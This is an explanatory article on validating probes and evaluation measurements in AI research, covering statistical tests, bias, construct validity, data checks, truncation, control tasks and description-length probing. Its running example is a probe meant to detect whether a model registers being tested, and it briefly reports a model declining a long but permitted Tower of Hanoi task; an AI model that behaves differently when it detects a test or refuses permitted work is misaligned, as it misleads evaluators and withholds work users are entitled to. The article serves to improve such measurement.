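# Validating probes and other measurement tools before hypothesis testing in AI research

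## What makes a measurement valid, and why can a significance test not show it?

Much AI research concerns properties that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a language model represents a sentence as false, or whether it distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Researchers call a hidden property like this a construct. To study it, they build a tool that turns something observable, such as the model's answers or the numbers it computes internally, into a score, and then run a statistical test on the scores.

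Validation is the separate task of checking whether the score measures the construct. Psychologists developed much of the theory in the 1950s for tests of intelligence and personality. They faced the same difficulty, because they could not observe a trait such as anxiety directly and had to infer it from a questionnaire score.

### From a prompt to a p-value

In a hypothetical study, a researcher suspects that a model treats formally worded requests as tests more often than casually worded ones. She writes equal numbers of formal and casual prompts and runs each through the model. The model is a neural network, which converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer as it produces a reply. She records the activations at one layer for every prompt.

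Next she needs a probe, a simple classifier or direction that turns activations into a score for some concept. A common form multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. She takes labelled prompts, some from known tests and some from ordinary users, and chooses the weights that best separate the two groups. Then she checks how well the score predicts the labels of examples she held back, which is the probe's decodability. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose her probe's AUROC is 0.95.

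Every formal and casual prompt now has a score. She subtracts one group's average score from the other's and divides the difference by its standard error, which is how much the difference would typically vary by chance from one sample of prompts to the next. This gives a z-score, which she uses to compute a p-value.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here that model includes the null hypothesis that formal and casual prompts have the same average score. So p = 0.03 means that if the null hypothesis and every other assumption held, 3% of repeated studies would show a difference at least this large. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being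 true.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of differences that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% is how often the procedure's intervals would contain the true value over many studies, if all the assumptions hold. Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. Trained people often get this wrong. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology instructors, and found misinterpretations in every group.

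Even a correctly interpreted p-value cannot show that a measurement is valid. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value bears on the whole set of assumptions at once, so a very small one does not indicate which assumption failed. The researcher's conclusion about formal prompts depends on the assumption that a difference in probe scores reflects a difference in what the model represents about being tested. The calculation does not test this assumption. It uses only the scores and their group labels, and would return the same p-value if the same numbers were word counts. Wasserstein and Lazar accordingly list measurement quality among the things researchers must consider in addition to the p-value.

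### Random and systematic error

*Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, a guide for reviewers of environmental studies, splits the error in any estimate into two parts. Random error scatters results around the true value. Systematic error, or bias, is a consistent deviation caused by a flaw in the study's design or conduct. A larger sample can reduce random error but not bias.

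*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) models each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors average zero, as with a decent ruler, the mean of many measurements converges on the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, according to a study that Jacobs and Wallach cite. An estimate of the height difference between men and women based on these profiles will therefore be too large, and collecting more profiles will not correct it.

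The same thing can happen to the researcher with her probe. Suppose the truth is that her formal and casual prompts do not differ at all in the concept, so that the right answer is zero. Formal wording tends to run longer, however, and suppose that the extra length raises the probe's score by 0.1 standard deviations. With n prompts in each group and scores measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). The expected z is therefore

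z ≈ 0.1 / √(2/n) = 0.1 × √(n/2).

| Prompts per group | Expected z | p-value at that z | 95% interval around a difference of 0.1 | Share of repeated studies with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.48 | −0.18 to 0.38 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.025 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | about 10⁻¹² | 0.07 to 0.13 | nearly all |

If the measurement were valid, the last column would be 5% in every row. Instead, the false conclusion becomes nearly certain as the sample grows, and the interval narrows around the wrong number. Correcting for multiple comparisons, the standard way to limit chance findings across many tests, would not help either. The p-value in the bottom row would still be significant after a correction for a million tests.

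Rejecting the hypothesis that the two groups have equal average scores is correct here, because the averages do differ. The researcher's mistake is to then interpret the difference in scores as a difference in the concept.

A bias can be larger than the 0.1 standard deviations that a careful reader of the interval might dismiss as a small effect. At 0.5 standard deviations, the expected z is already 3.5 with only 100 prompts per group. Matching the two sets on length would remove this particular shift, but somebody would first have to suspect length, and nobody can tell that from the p-value.

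This problem has appeared in real surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared three surveys with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The two large surveys, each with more than 10,000 respondents, persistently overestimated uptake. The smallest survey was an order of magnitude smaller, yet its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which studies the 2024 US presidential election, derives the growth rate shown in the table. When willingness to respond correlates with voting preference and other things stay fixed, z grows with the square root of the sample size.

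*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* simulates drug safety data in which an exposure has no effect on an outcome, but a third variable weakly raises the probability of both. This is even closer to the prompt example, where prompt length is the third variable. The correct relative risk is 1, but as the simulated sample grows, the estimate settles on a higher value (about 1.17, going by the probabilities in the simulation) and the interval narrows around it.

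### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement remains when incidental choices change. Classical test theory, the standard account in psychology, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If true scores contribute a variance of 7 and error contributes 3, reliability is 0.7. As an example of an unreliable measurement, Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years of experience who received 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the following year.

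Reliability is necessary, but it does not protect against the length problem. The formal prompts are just as long on the second run, so the same shift recurs, and the formula includes it in the "true" score. Higher reliability can even make the problem worse. If random noise made up three quarters of the variance in the probe's scores and the researcher removed it all, the standard deviation would halve. The same shift would then be 0.2 standard deviations, and the expected z at 1,000 prompts per group would double to 4.5.

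Low reliability also distorts results, and a larger sample does not always correct this. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes studies that correlate people's scores when each person has completed only a few trials. Noise in the individual scores pulls the correlation towards zero, and adding more people only narrows the interval around the weakened value.

Construct validity concerns what a reliable score measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the concept for cases where no accepted standard exists. An employer who only wants to predict job performance needs only to correlate a test with performance, but claiming that the test measures an attribute requires more evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam.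 The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students have more to lose.

More correlations help to decide what the imagined test measures. It also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which counts against the idea that it measures ambition. Each correlation checks a prediction from a theory of how anxiety relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of predicted relations a nomological network. They write that rejecting a null hypothesis "does not finish the job of construct validation," because they want to know the degree of validity.

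We can sometimes put rough bounds on how valid a test is. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 16%, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. The same calculation works for a probe whose score correlates .40 with prompt length, if the concept it is meant to measure is unrelated to length.

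Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described two kinds of evidence needed to show that a measurement is valid. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence is the absence of high correlations with measures of constructs that are supposed to be different. To collect both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and tabulates every correlation.

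Campbell and Fiske reanalysed 1934 data on schoolchildren, in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings were fairly reliable (.82 for courtesy), but they mostly reflected the rating method, probably something like a general impression of each child.

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones, and they treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. By that standard, if two probes trained on the same labelled prompts give similar scores, this is mainly evidence of reliability, because any flaw in the prompts may well affect both probes.

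Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, added that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives a score, not to the test itself. A probe could therefore be good enough to pick out benchmark questions but useless as evidence that a model registers being tested. He named two general threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, it also picks up other things, for instance when clues in a question's format let people answer correctly without the skill being tested.

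Jacobs and Wallach brought this body of work to computing, where they found it largely missing. They argued that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalization, the concrete procedure that stands in for it, and to check mainly whether a model predicts well on new data. In one of their examples, some US healthcare models selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. Similarly, the researcher's AUROC of 0.95 shows that her score predicts the labels, but not whether the labels capture the construct.

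They also warn that agreement with other measures can be misleading. Scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to rate defendants' risk of reoffending, would probably agree with other scores that count arrests as crimes, and all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade other models' outputs.

### Validating the instrument first

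In pharmacology, an assay is a laboratory procedure that measures how much of a substance a sample contains or how strongly the substance acts. *Measurement Validity*, a May 2026 specification for research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that a pharmacologist validates the assay before drawing conclusions about the drug. If nobody has established the assay's precision and selectivity, even a large measured effect doesn't support a conclusion about the drug. The order also matters because a doubtful instrument needs a different remedy from a doubtful claim. The instrument needs controls and baselines, which researchers can often add without changing the claim about the drug or the model.

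Measurement tools in AI research are somewhat harder to validate than chemical assays. A chemist can test an assay on a sample prepared with a known quantity of a drug, but nobody can prepare a model with a known quantity of deception. Researchers have some cases where the right answer is beyond dispute, as when one team put a dead salmon through a brain scanner. For most constructs, though, they have to argue for validity from several kinds of partial evidence, as Cronbach and Meehl did for anxiety.

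A measurement can go wrong in several distinct ways:

- The score changes when only incidental choices change.
- The score covers too little of the construct.
- The score also responds to some other attribute, such as length.
- The score reflects the measuring method more than the thing measured.
- The labels or reference measure behind the score are themselves wrong.
- The score has a sound meaning in one setting, and researchers carry it into another where it does not.

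## What should be checked in the raw data first?

Some of these faults are visible to anyone who opens the data files. Statisticians call the search for them initial data analysis, which comes after data collection and before any analysis that bears on the research question. Huebner (2026), in *Marianne's Measures*, quotes the statistician Christopher Chatfield, who recommended it in 1985, and complains that most statistics courses still leave it out.

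Huebner belongs to a group within the STRATOS Initiative, an international collaboration on the analysis of observational studies, that has turned the idea into a procedure. Baillie, le Cessie and colleagues (2022), in *Ten simple rules for initial data analysis*, divide it into six phases:

1. Document where the data came from, what each variable means, which values are plausible and how missing values appear.
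2. Clean the data by finding errors and correcting them where possible. Do this in code, and never overwrite the source file.
3. Screen the data by describing how each variable is distributed and which values are missing.
4. Report the findings to the research team.
5. Update the analysis plan if the data do not suit it.
6. Publish whatever affects how readers should interpret the results.

They warn that setting up and understanding the data can take 50% to 80% of a researcher's time.

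During initial data analysis, the analyst doesn't try to answer the research question. This distinguishes it from exploratory analysis, which uses many of the same plots to look for new hypotheses. In the study of formal and casual prompts, the researcher may check how long the prompts are, how many activations are missing and whether many of the probe's scores cluster at one value. She doesn't yet compare the two groups' average scores, because seeing the answer before deciding how to analyze the data can bias the test.

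It is hard to tell from published papers how much of this checking takes place. Huebner, Vach and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden analyses*, reviewed 25 observational studies from five leading medical journals. Ten mentioned data cleaning, usually in general terms and without counting the errors found. Careful analysis later is no substitute for checking the raw data. Huebner recalls that Student in 1908 and Fisher in 1925, two founders of modern statistics, analysed the same sleep data by different methods and reached the same wrong conclusion because the dataset was mislabelled.

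### Why summaries are not enough

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four datasets of 11 points each, now known as Anscombe's quartet. In all four, x averages 9 with a variance of 11, y averages 7.5 with a variance of about 4.1, the correlation is 0.82, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. A test of the slope gives p ≈ 0.002 for each dataset.

The four datasets look very different when plotted. One shows a noisy linear trend, which the fitted line describes reasonably well, and another follows a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line, but one outlier makes the fitted line steeper. In the last, ten points share the same x value, so the slope can't be estimated without the eleventh.

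Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, asked whether having a hypothesis makes people less likely to plot their data. They gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people, in separate files for men and women. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a picture of a waving gorilla. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differ in average steps, and to report anything else they could conclude. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data.

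In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a reanalysis by two statisticians, 14 of the 19 students with hypotheses missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without. So 26% of the first group found it and 64% of the second, a ratio of about 2.4. Yanai and Lercher write that the second group was almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is the odds ratio (4.8). Their p-value of 0.034 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.040. In the reanalysis, the data were about six times more likely if hypotheses hinder discovery than if they make no difference. The reanalysts call this modest evidence, and it could hardly be stronger with only 33 students.

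Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that the gorilla experiment resembles a magician's misdirection, that a gorilla has no scientific relevance to health data, and that nobody looks at data without some expectation. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, replied that the gorilla only showed whether students had plotted the data. This reply seems sufficient for validation, because a correlation computed from points that draw a gorilla is meaningless, and only a plot reveals the problem. But Felin and colleagues are surely right that people find things more easily when they know what to look for, which is a reason to check the data against a list of known faults.

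### Qualitative evidence in a young field

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that looking at individual cases matters even more in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. They say mature sciences can rely on summary statistics because they have a short list of plausible hypotheses and know what their standard measures mean, while interpretability has neither advantage. They criticise papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property, and then measure it rigorously, when the main doubt is whether the metric tracks the property at all.

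They include their own work in this. They tried a change to dictionary learning, a method that breaks a model's activations into features that researchers hope to interpret individually. The summary statistics looked promising, and they didn't realise these were misleading until they inspected the features.

Olah and Jermyn also propose that an observation is convincing if it contains structure that is too intricate to be noise and could only have come from the thing being studied. Robert Hooke did not need a p-value when he saw cells under a microscope, because no lens flaw could have produced them. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network, fail this standard because most of their structure comes from the original image.

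It is very easy for researchers to fool themselves with qualitative work. A few vivid transcripts can prove that a fault exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, so researchers also need to count how often it occurs.

### Reading transcripts and prompts

A language-model study produces transcripts, which record everything that went into and came out of the model, including any reasoning and tool use. Someone should read a sample of them before computing scores, preferably without knowing which condition each came from. A random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects a tenth of the transcripts, but only about a one in four chance if the fault affects one in a hundred. To find rarer faults, the reader can sort the transcripts by length, score or running time and look at both ends. Reading a few near the median also helps show what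 a typical score represents.

Large studies produce more data than anyone can read. Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* suggests finding an automatic measure of whatever the researcher is looking for. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents (models that act through tools), used a language model to search its logs and then had people check a sample of what the model flagged.

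The next thing to inspect is the exact text that reached the model, after the software has filled in every template. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the model's provider and the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). These instructions can conflict. The benchmark AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, and the paper lists clashes between instructions to abstain and scaffold prompts as a cause of lower accuracy.

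Formatting alone can produce a false result. Chat models are trained with particular markers around each message, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy fell significantly when prompts didn't match the training format. A researcher who gives two models the same template may therefore wrongly conclude that one is less capable. In a probe study, a template that adds a closing line in only one condition could make the probe read activations at different points in the text.

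The prompt can also contain the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that an agent in the official repository of TAU-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, had real benchmark examples in its prompt. The researchers noticed this only after evaluating the agent, and removed its results.

### Truncated answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers usually cap how many a model may produce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how a cap copied from an older setup cuts off a reasoning model while it is still working through the problem, so the model scores zero because it never states an answer.

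Cutting off responses can greatly lower measured accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a cap of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of a model's responses to maths problems, and accuracy was 51.55%. With a cap of 512 tokens, 3.0% were cut off and accuracy was 92.04%. An unfinished response is not always wrong, though. Only 40.8% of responses finished under the 256-token cap, so at least a tenth of all responses were correct despite being cut off.

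A token cap affects some models more than others, so it can change their ranking as well as lower their scores. *Broken Chains* (2026) cut the token budget of four models to 10% of what they needed on a maths competition. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models fell to 0%, while Grok still scored 83%.

In this invented example, a cap on answer length produces a significant difference between two equally good models. Each model answers 500 maths problems drawn at random from the same pool, and each would solve 450 without the cap. Model B writes longer solutions, so the cap cuts off 60 of its answers but only 10 of model A's. The scoring code marks every unfinished answer as wrong.

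| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with enough room | 450 | 450 |
| Answers that hit the cap | 10 | 60 |
| Correct answers lost to the cap | 9 | 54 |
| Recorded accuracy | 441 of 500 (88.2%) | 396 of 500 (79.2%) |

The recorded difference is 9 percentage points with a standard error of 2.3, which gives z = 3.9 and p ≈ 0.0001. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 13.5 points. More generally, if both models have the same accuracy a on all problems, including those that hit the cap, and the cap stops them at rates t_A and t_B, the false gap is

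a × (t_B − t_A) = 0.9 × (0.12 − 0.02) = 0.09.

Dropping the unfinished answers works here, since 441 of 490 and 396 of 440 are both 90%, but only because the cap cut off answers to easy and hard problems alike. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, so a cap can cut off more of them. If model B would have solved only 30 of its 60 unfinished problems, the recorded data would be the same, but its true total would be 426, and dropping the unfinished answers would hide a real difference. Because the scores are identical in both cases, the remedy is to raise the cap and run the model again.

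Some studies handle truncation well. *TREK* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, counted truncations for each of its 15 models. One model hit the limit on 113 tasks but still submitted a plan on 110 of them, so the limit did not explain its low score. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared two training methods and found that one hit the limit on 25.7% of a set of problems and the other on 12.5%. It reported that comparison only descriptively, following its evaluation plan.

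### Empty answers and refusals

A model's reasoning can also use up its whole output budget, leaving no visible answer. In *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of how models answer questions about history, one model gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time and another about 80%. Switching off reasoning in both models and giving the second a larger output budget raised these rates to about 95% and 99%. However, any comparison with a model that still reasons now reflects their different settings as well as any differences between the models.

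Refusals need a separate count, because many scoring programs treat them as wrong answers. For example, Claude Opus 4 declined to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks, which takes at least 1,023 moves, calling the task extremely tedious and error-prone. Its response still showed that it could implement the algorithm, but a reader who saw only its score of zero might conclude that it couldn't solve the puzzle. Kirgis and colleagues add that some models stop engaging without explanation, which is harder to detect than an open refusal.

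Empty answers bias results in different directions depending on what the study measures. They make a model look incapable on a maths test but safe on a test of harmful behaviour, because they contain nothing harmful.

### Duplicates, overlap and wrong labels

Duplicates make a study look larger than it is. Suppose a dataset contains every prompt four times and the model responds identically each time. Counting the four copies as independent observations halves the standard error and doubles z. A z of 1.0 (p = 0.32) becomes 2.0 (p = 0.046), so a result consistent with chance appears statistically significant.

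Overlap between training and test examples inflates measured decodability, because the probe can score well on test examples that match or nearly match its training examples. Prompts that share a template and differ only in a name are harder to find than exact copies, and a random split will put them in both sets. Keeping all prompts from the same template in one set avoids this.

Wrong labels usually have the opposite effect. If a share e of the labels in each of two equally large classes is wrong at random, a probe with a true AUROC of A will show

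A × (1 − 2e) + e.

Huebner says that even the best-curated datasets may contain about 5% errors. At that rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would appear to score about 0.91, so the researcher would underrate it. Errors that fall mostly in one condition are more dangerous because they can create a difference between conditions. If somebody swaps the names of the conditions, the conclusion reverses while the p-value stays the same. It's therefore worth relabelling a small random sample by hand, and checking the scoring code too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

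### Tools and reasoning

Researchers have run experiments with a model's reasoning accidentally switched off and tested agents whose scaffold was broken. Either mistake can lead them to conclude that a model lacks an ability when the setup hindered the model from using it. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool-use errors accounted for more than 50% of failed tasks in some evaluations, and that adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%.

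Researchers should first count how many tool calls each run contains and how many succeeded, and measure how long the reasoning was. These are better evidence of what happened in a run than the configuration file, which records what somebody asked for. Some failed calls may be the model's own fault, so researchers still have to read the error messages.

### Plotting by condition

These counts are most useful when plotted separately for each condition. In the earlier study, a plot of prompt length would have revealed the longer formal prompts that shifted the probe's scores. Output length, refusals and tool calls are worth plotting the same way. The outcome can stay pooled across conditions until the analysis plan is fixed, and even a pooled plot will show whether there are suspiciously many zeros.

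Researchers should also check the order in which they ran the conditions. The statistician Terry Speed, in a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, describes asking colleagues whether their data contain batch effects, which are differences caused by when the data were collected or on which machine. They say no, then admit that they haven't looked. Speed writes that artifacts are "frequently the largest effects" and that people look at their data less as they get more of it. Language-model studies have batches too. If the formal prompts ran on Monday and the casual ones on Tuesday, and the provider updated the model overnight, the update could cause the whole difference between them. Mixing the conditions within each run prevents this.

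Speed also recommends plotting a histogram of p-values when a study runs many tests, such as one for every layer of a model. If there is no effect and the tests' assumptions hold, the p-values should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Real effects add a peak near 0. A hump in the middle or near 1 suggests a fault in the analysis, such as standard errors that are too large.

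## Is the score coming from the probe or the wording rather than the model?

Even when the data are clean, a probe's high score may not come from the model. The researcher's probe separated known tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.95, but it may have learned the labels by itself during training. The wording of the prompts may also reveal the labels, in which case a classifier that doesn't use the model would do just as well.

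### How a probe can succeed by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe reveals what a model's activations encode or has only learned the task. The question arises because activations preserve much of the input text, usually including which word the model is processing.

Stanford NLP's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, which accompanies the paper, gives a toy example. Every word in an invented language belongs to class Q, R or S, but a model's activations take only two values, so the model doesn't distinguish R from S. If the activations also carry each word's identity, a probe can memorise which words linguists labelled R and which they labelled S. Its output will then separate the two classes even though the model does not. The post compares this to training a neural network to recognise objects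 in a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera recognises objects.

The risk that the score comes from the probe grows with the probe's flexibility. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, can learn much more complicated rules. With enough training data, a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property that someone could work out from the original text.

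### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's solution was to measure how well the same probe learns labels that the model cannot possibly have encoded. They used part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags, and ELMo, a language model from 2018. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe on the real tags and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, with roughly the same tag frequencies as in the real data. The word keeps this tag wherever it appears, so "love" gets the same one as a noun and as a verb.
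3. Train a new probe of the same design on the random tags, using the same activations, and measure its accuracy on the same held-out sentences.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

The task with random tags is called a control task, and a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

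| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large MLPs can also memorise most of the random ones, so their high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, which was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. It randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% on real labels and 93.0% on random ones.

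Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes words easier to identify. According to Stanford NLP's post, this reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better but doesn't settle it.

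### Control tasks for language models

A control task needs to give each recurring item, such as a word, a random label that stays the same wherever the item appears. If every example gets its own random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help on new examples, so even a very flexible probe will score near chance.

In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran controls with random labels on BERT and Llama models and concluded that their probes were highly selective. Control accuracies were between 0.49 and 0.53 on one task, classifying whether a sentence's subject is animate. But they describe the labels only as randomly sampled and do not mention giving each word a fixed label. If they drew a new label for each example, these results would not show that the probes were unable to memorise. The probes also did not always score clearly higher on real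 labels. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, one Llama probe scored 0.568 on real labels and 0.561 on random ones, with only 280 test pairs.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses more careful controls. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC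 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The researcher studying formal and casual prompts could do the same with templates by giving each one a random label and checking whether the probe can learn it. If she has put all the prompts from each template in the same set, either training or test, memorising templates won't help, and the probe's test accuracy on the random labels should be near chance.

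A probe can be highly selective without reading the target property. If test prompts are longer than ordinary ones, a probe that reads only length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it states that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

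Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. The control task's random tags depend on each word's identity, which the activations encode.

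### Description length

Accuracy after training does not show how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the activations. In the online version, sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to predict the next one. The better the prediction, the fewer bits the sender needs. The total is

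L = −Σ log₂ p(yₜ | xₜ, θₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the label of example t, xₜ is its activation, and θₜ₋₁ stands for the probe's weights after training on the earlier examples. A label that the probe gave a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, one at 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits, and one at 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. In practice, researchers retrain the probe after blocks of examples, since retraining after every label would take too long.

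A probe that finds a simple rule early needs few bits to encode the remaining labels, while one that must memorise each word needs many more whenever a new word appears. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes a variational version, which adds the prediction loss to a penalty for the probe's complexity. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution over the probe's weights has moved from a starting distribution.

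One of Voita and Titov's results shows why description length can be more informative than accuracy. Using ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, a two-layer MLP scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones. Its selectivity was therefore negative, which would suggest that the real tags were harder to extract. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit, while the random ones took 302. Without a probe, either set would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

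Description lengths are comparable only when the dataset and the type of probe are the same. They also have the same weakness as selectivity, because labels that follow prompt length take few bits to transmit.

### The dispute over simple probes

Both methods favour probes that extract a property easily. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

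I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's average prediction cost, H_q(T | R), can never be lower than H(T | R), so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in a representation. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so restricting the probe only leads to an underestimate. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation encoding it.

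Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A lookup table with no learned weights would be the best possible probe for random tags, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They question penalising memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising words. The obvious reply is that the labels a probe memorises come from human annotators, while the question was what the model had learned.

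Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem weakens the case for measuring information at all. If every sentence produces different activations, then the activations determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. This would be true even of a model that had learned almost nothing, provided it kept its inputs distinct. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that future work should focus on ease of extraction, which they say nobody had yet defined well.

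So the two sides mostly disagree about which question to ask. The best available probe is the right tool for showing that activations contain some information, but if the property can be computed from the text, we can usually tell in advance that they do. Showing that the model has put the information into an accessible form requires a restricted probe, and the researcher should state the restriction. It helps to run both kinds of probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated an analysis with a one-hidden-layer MLP, which scored 0.969 against the linear probe's 0.961 in one case and 0.525 against 0.560 in another. The second pair suggests that the linear probe's low score was not caused by its simplicity.

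Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. For English part-of-speech tags, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT reduced it to 0.23 and fastText to 0.39, so most of what the probe found was available from the words alone. BERT did better than fastText on this task in only five of eleven languages.

### Surface baselines

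A surface baseline is a classifier that uses only the input's wording, length or format. The most common one uses a bag of words, which records how often words occur but not their order. Others use short strings of characters, punctuation or the share of digits. For length, the researcher can rank the prompts from shortest to longest and compute the AUROC directly, without a classifier.

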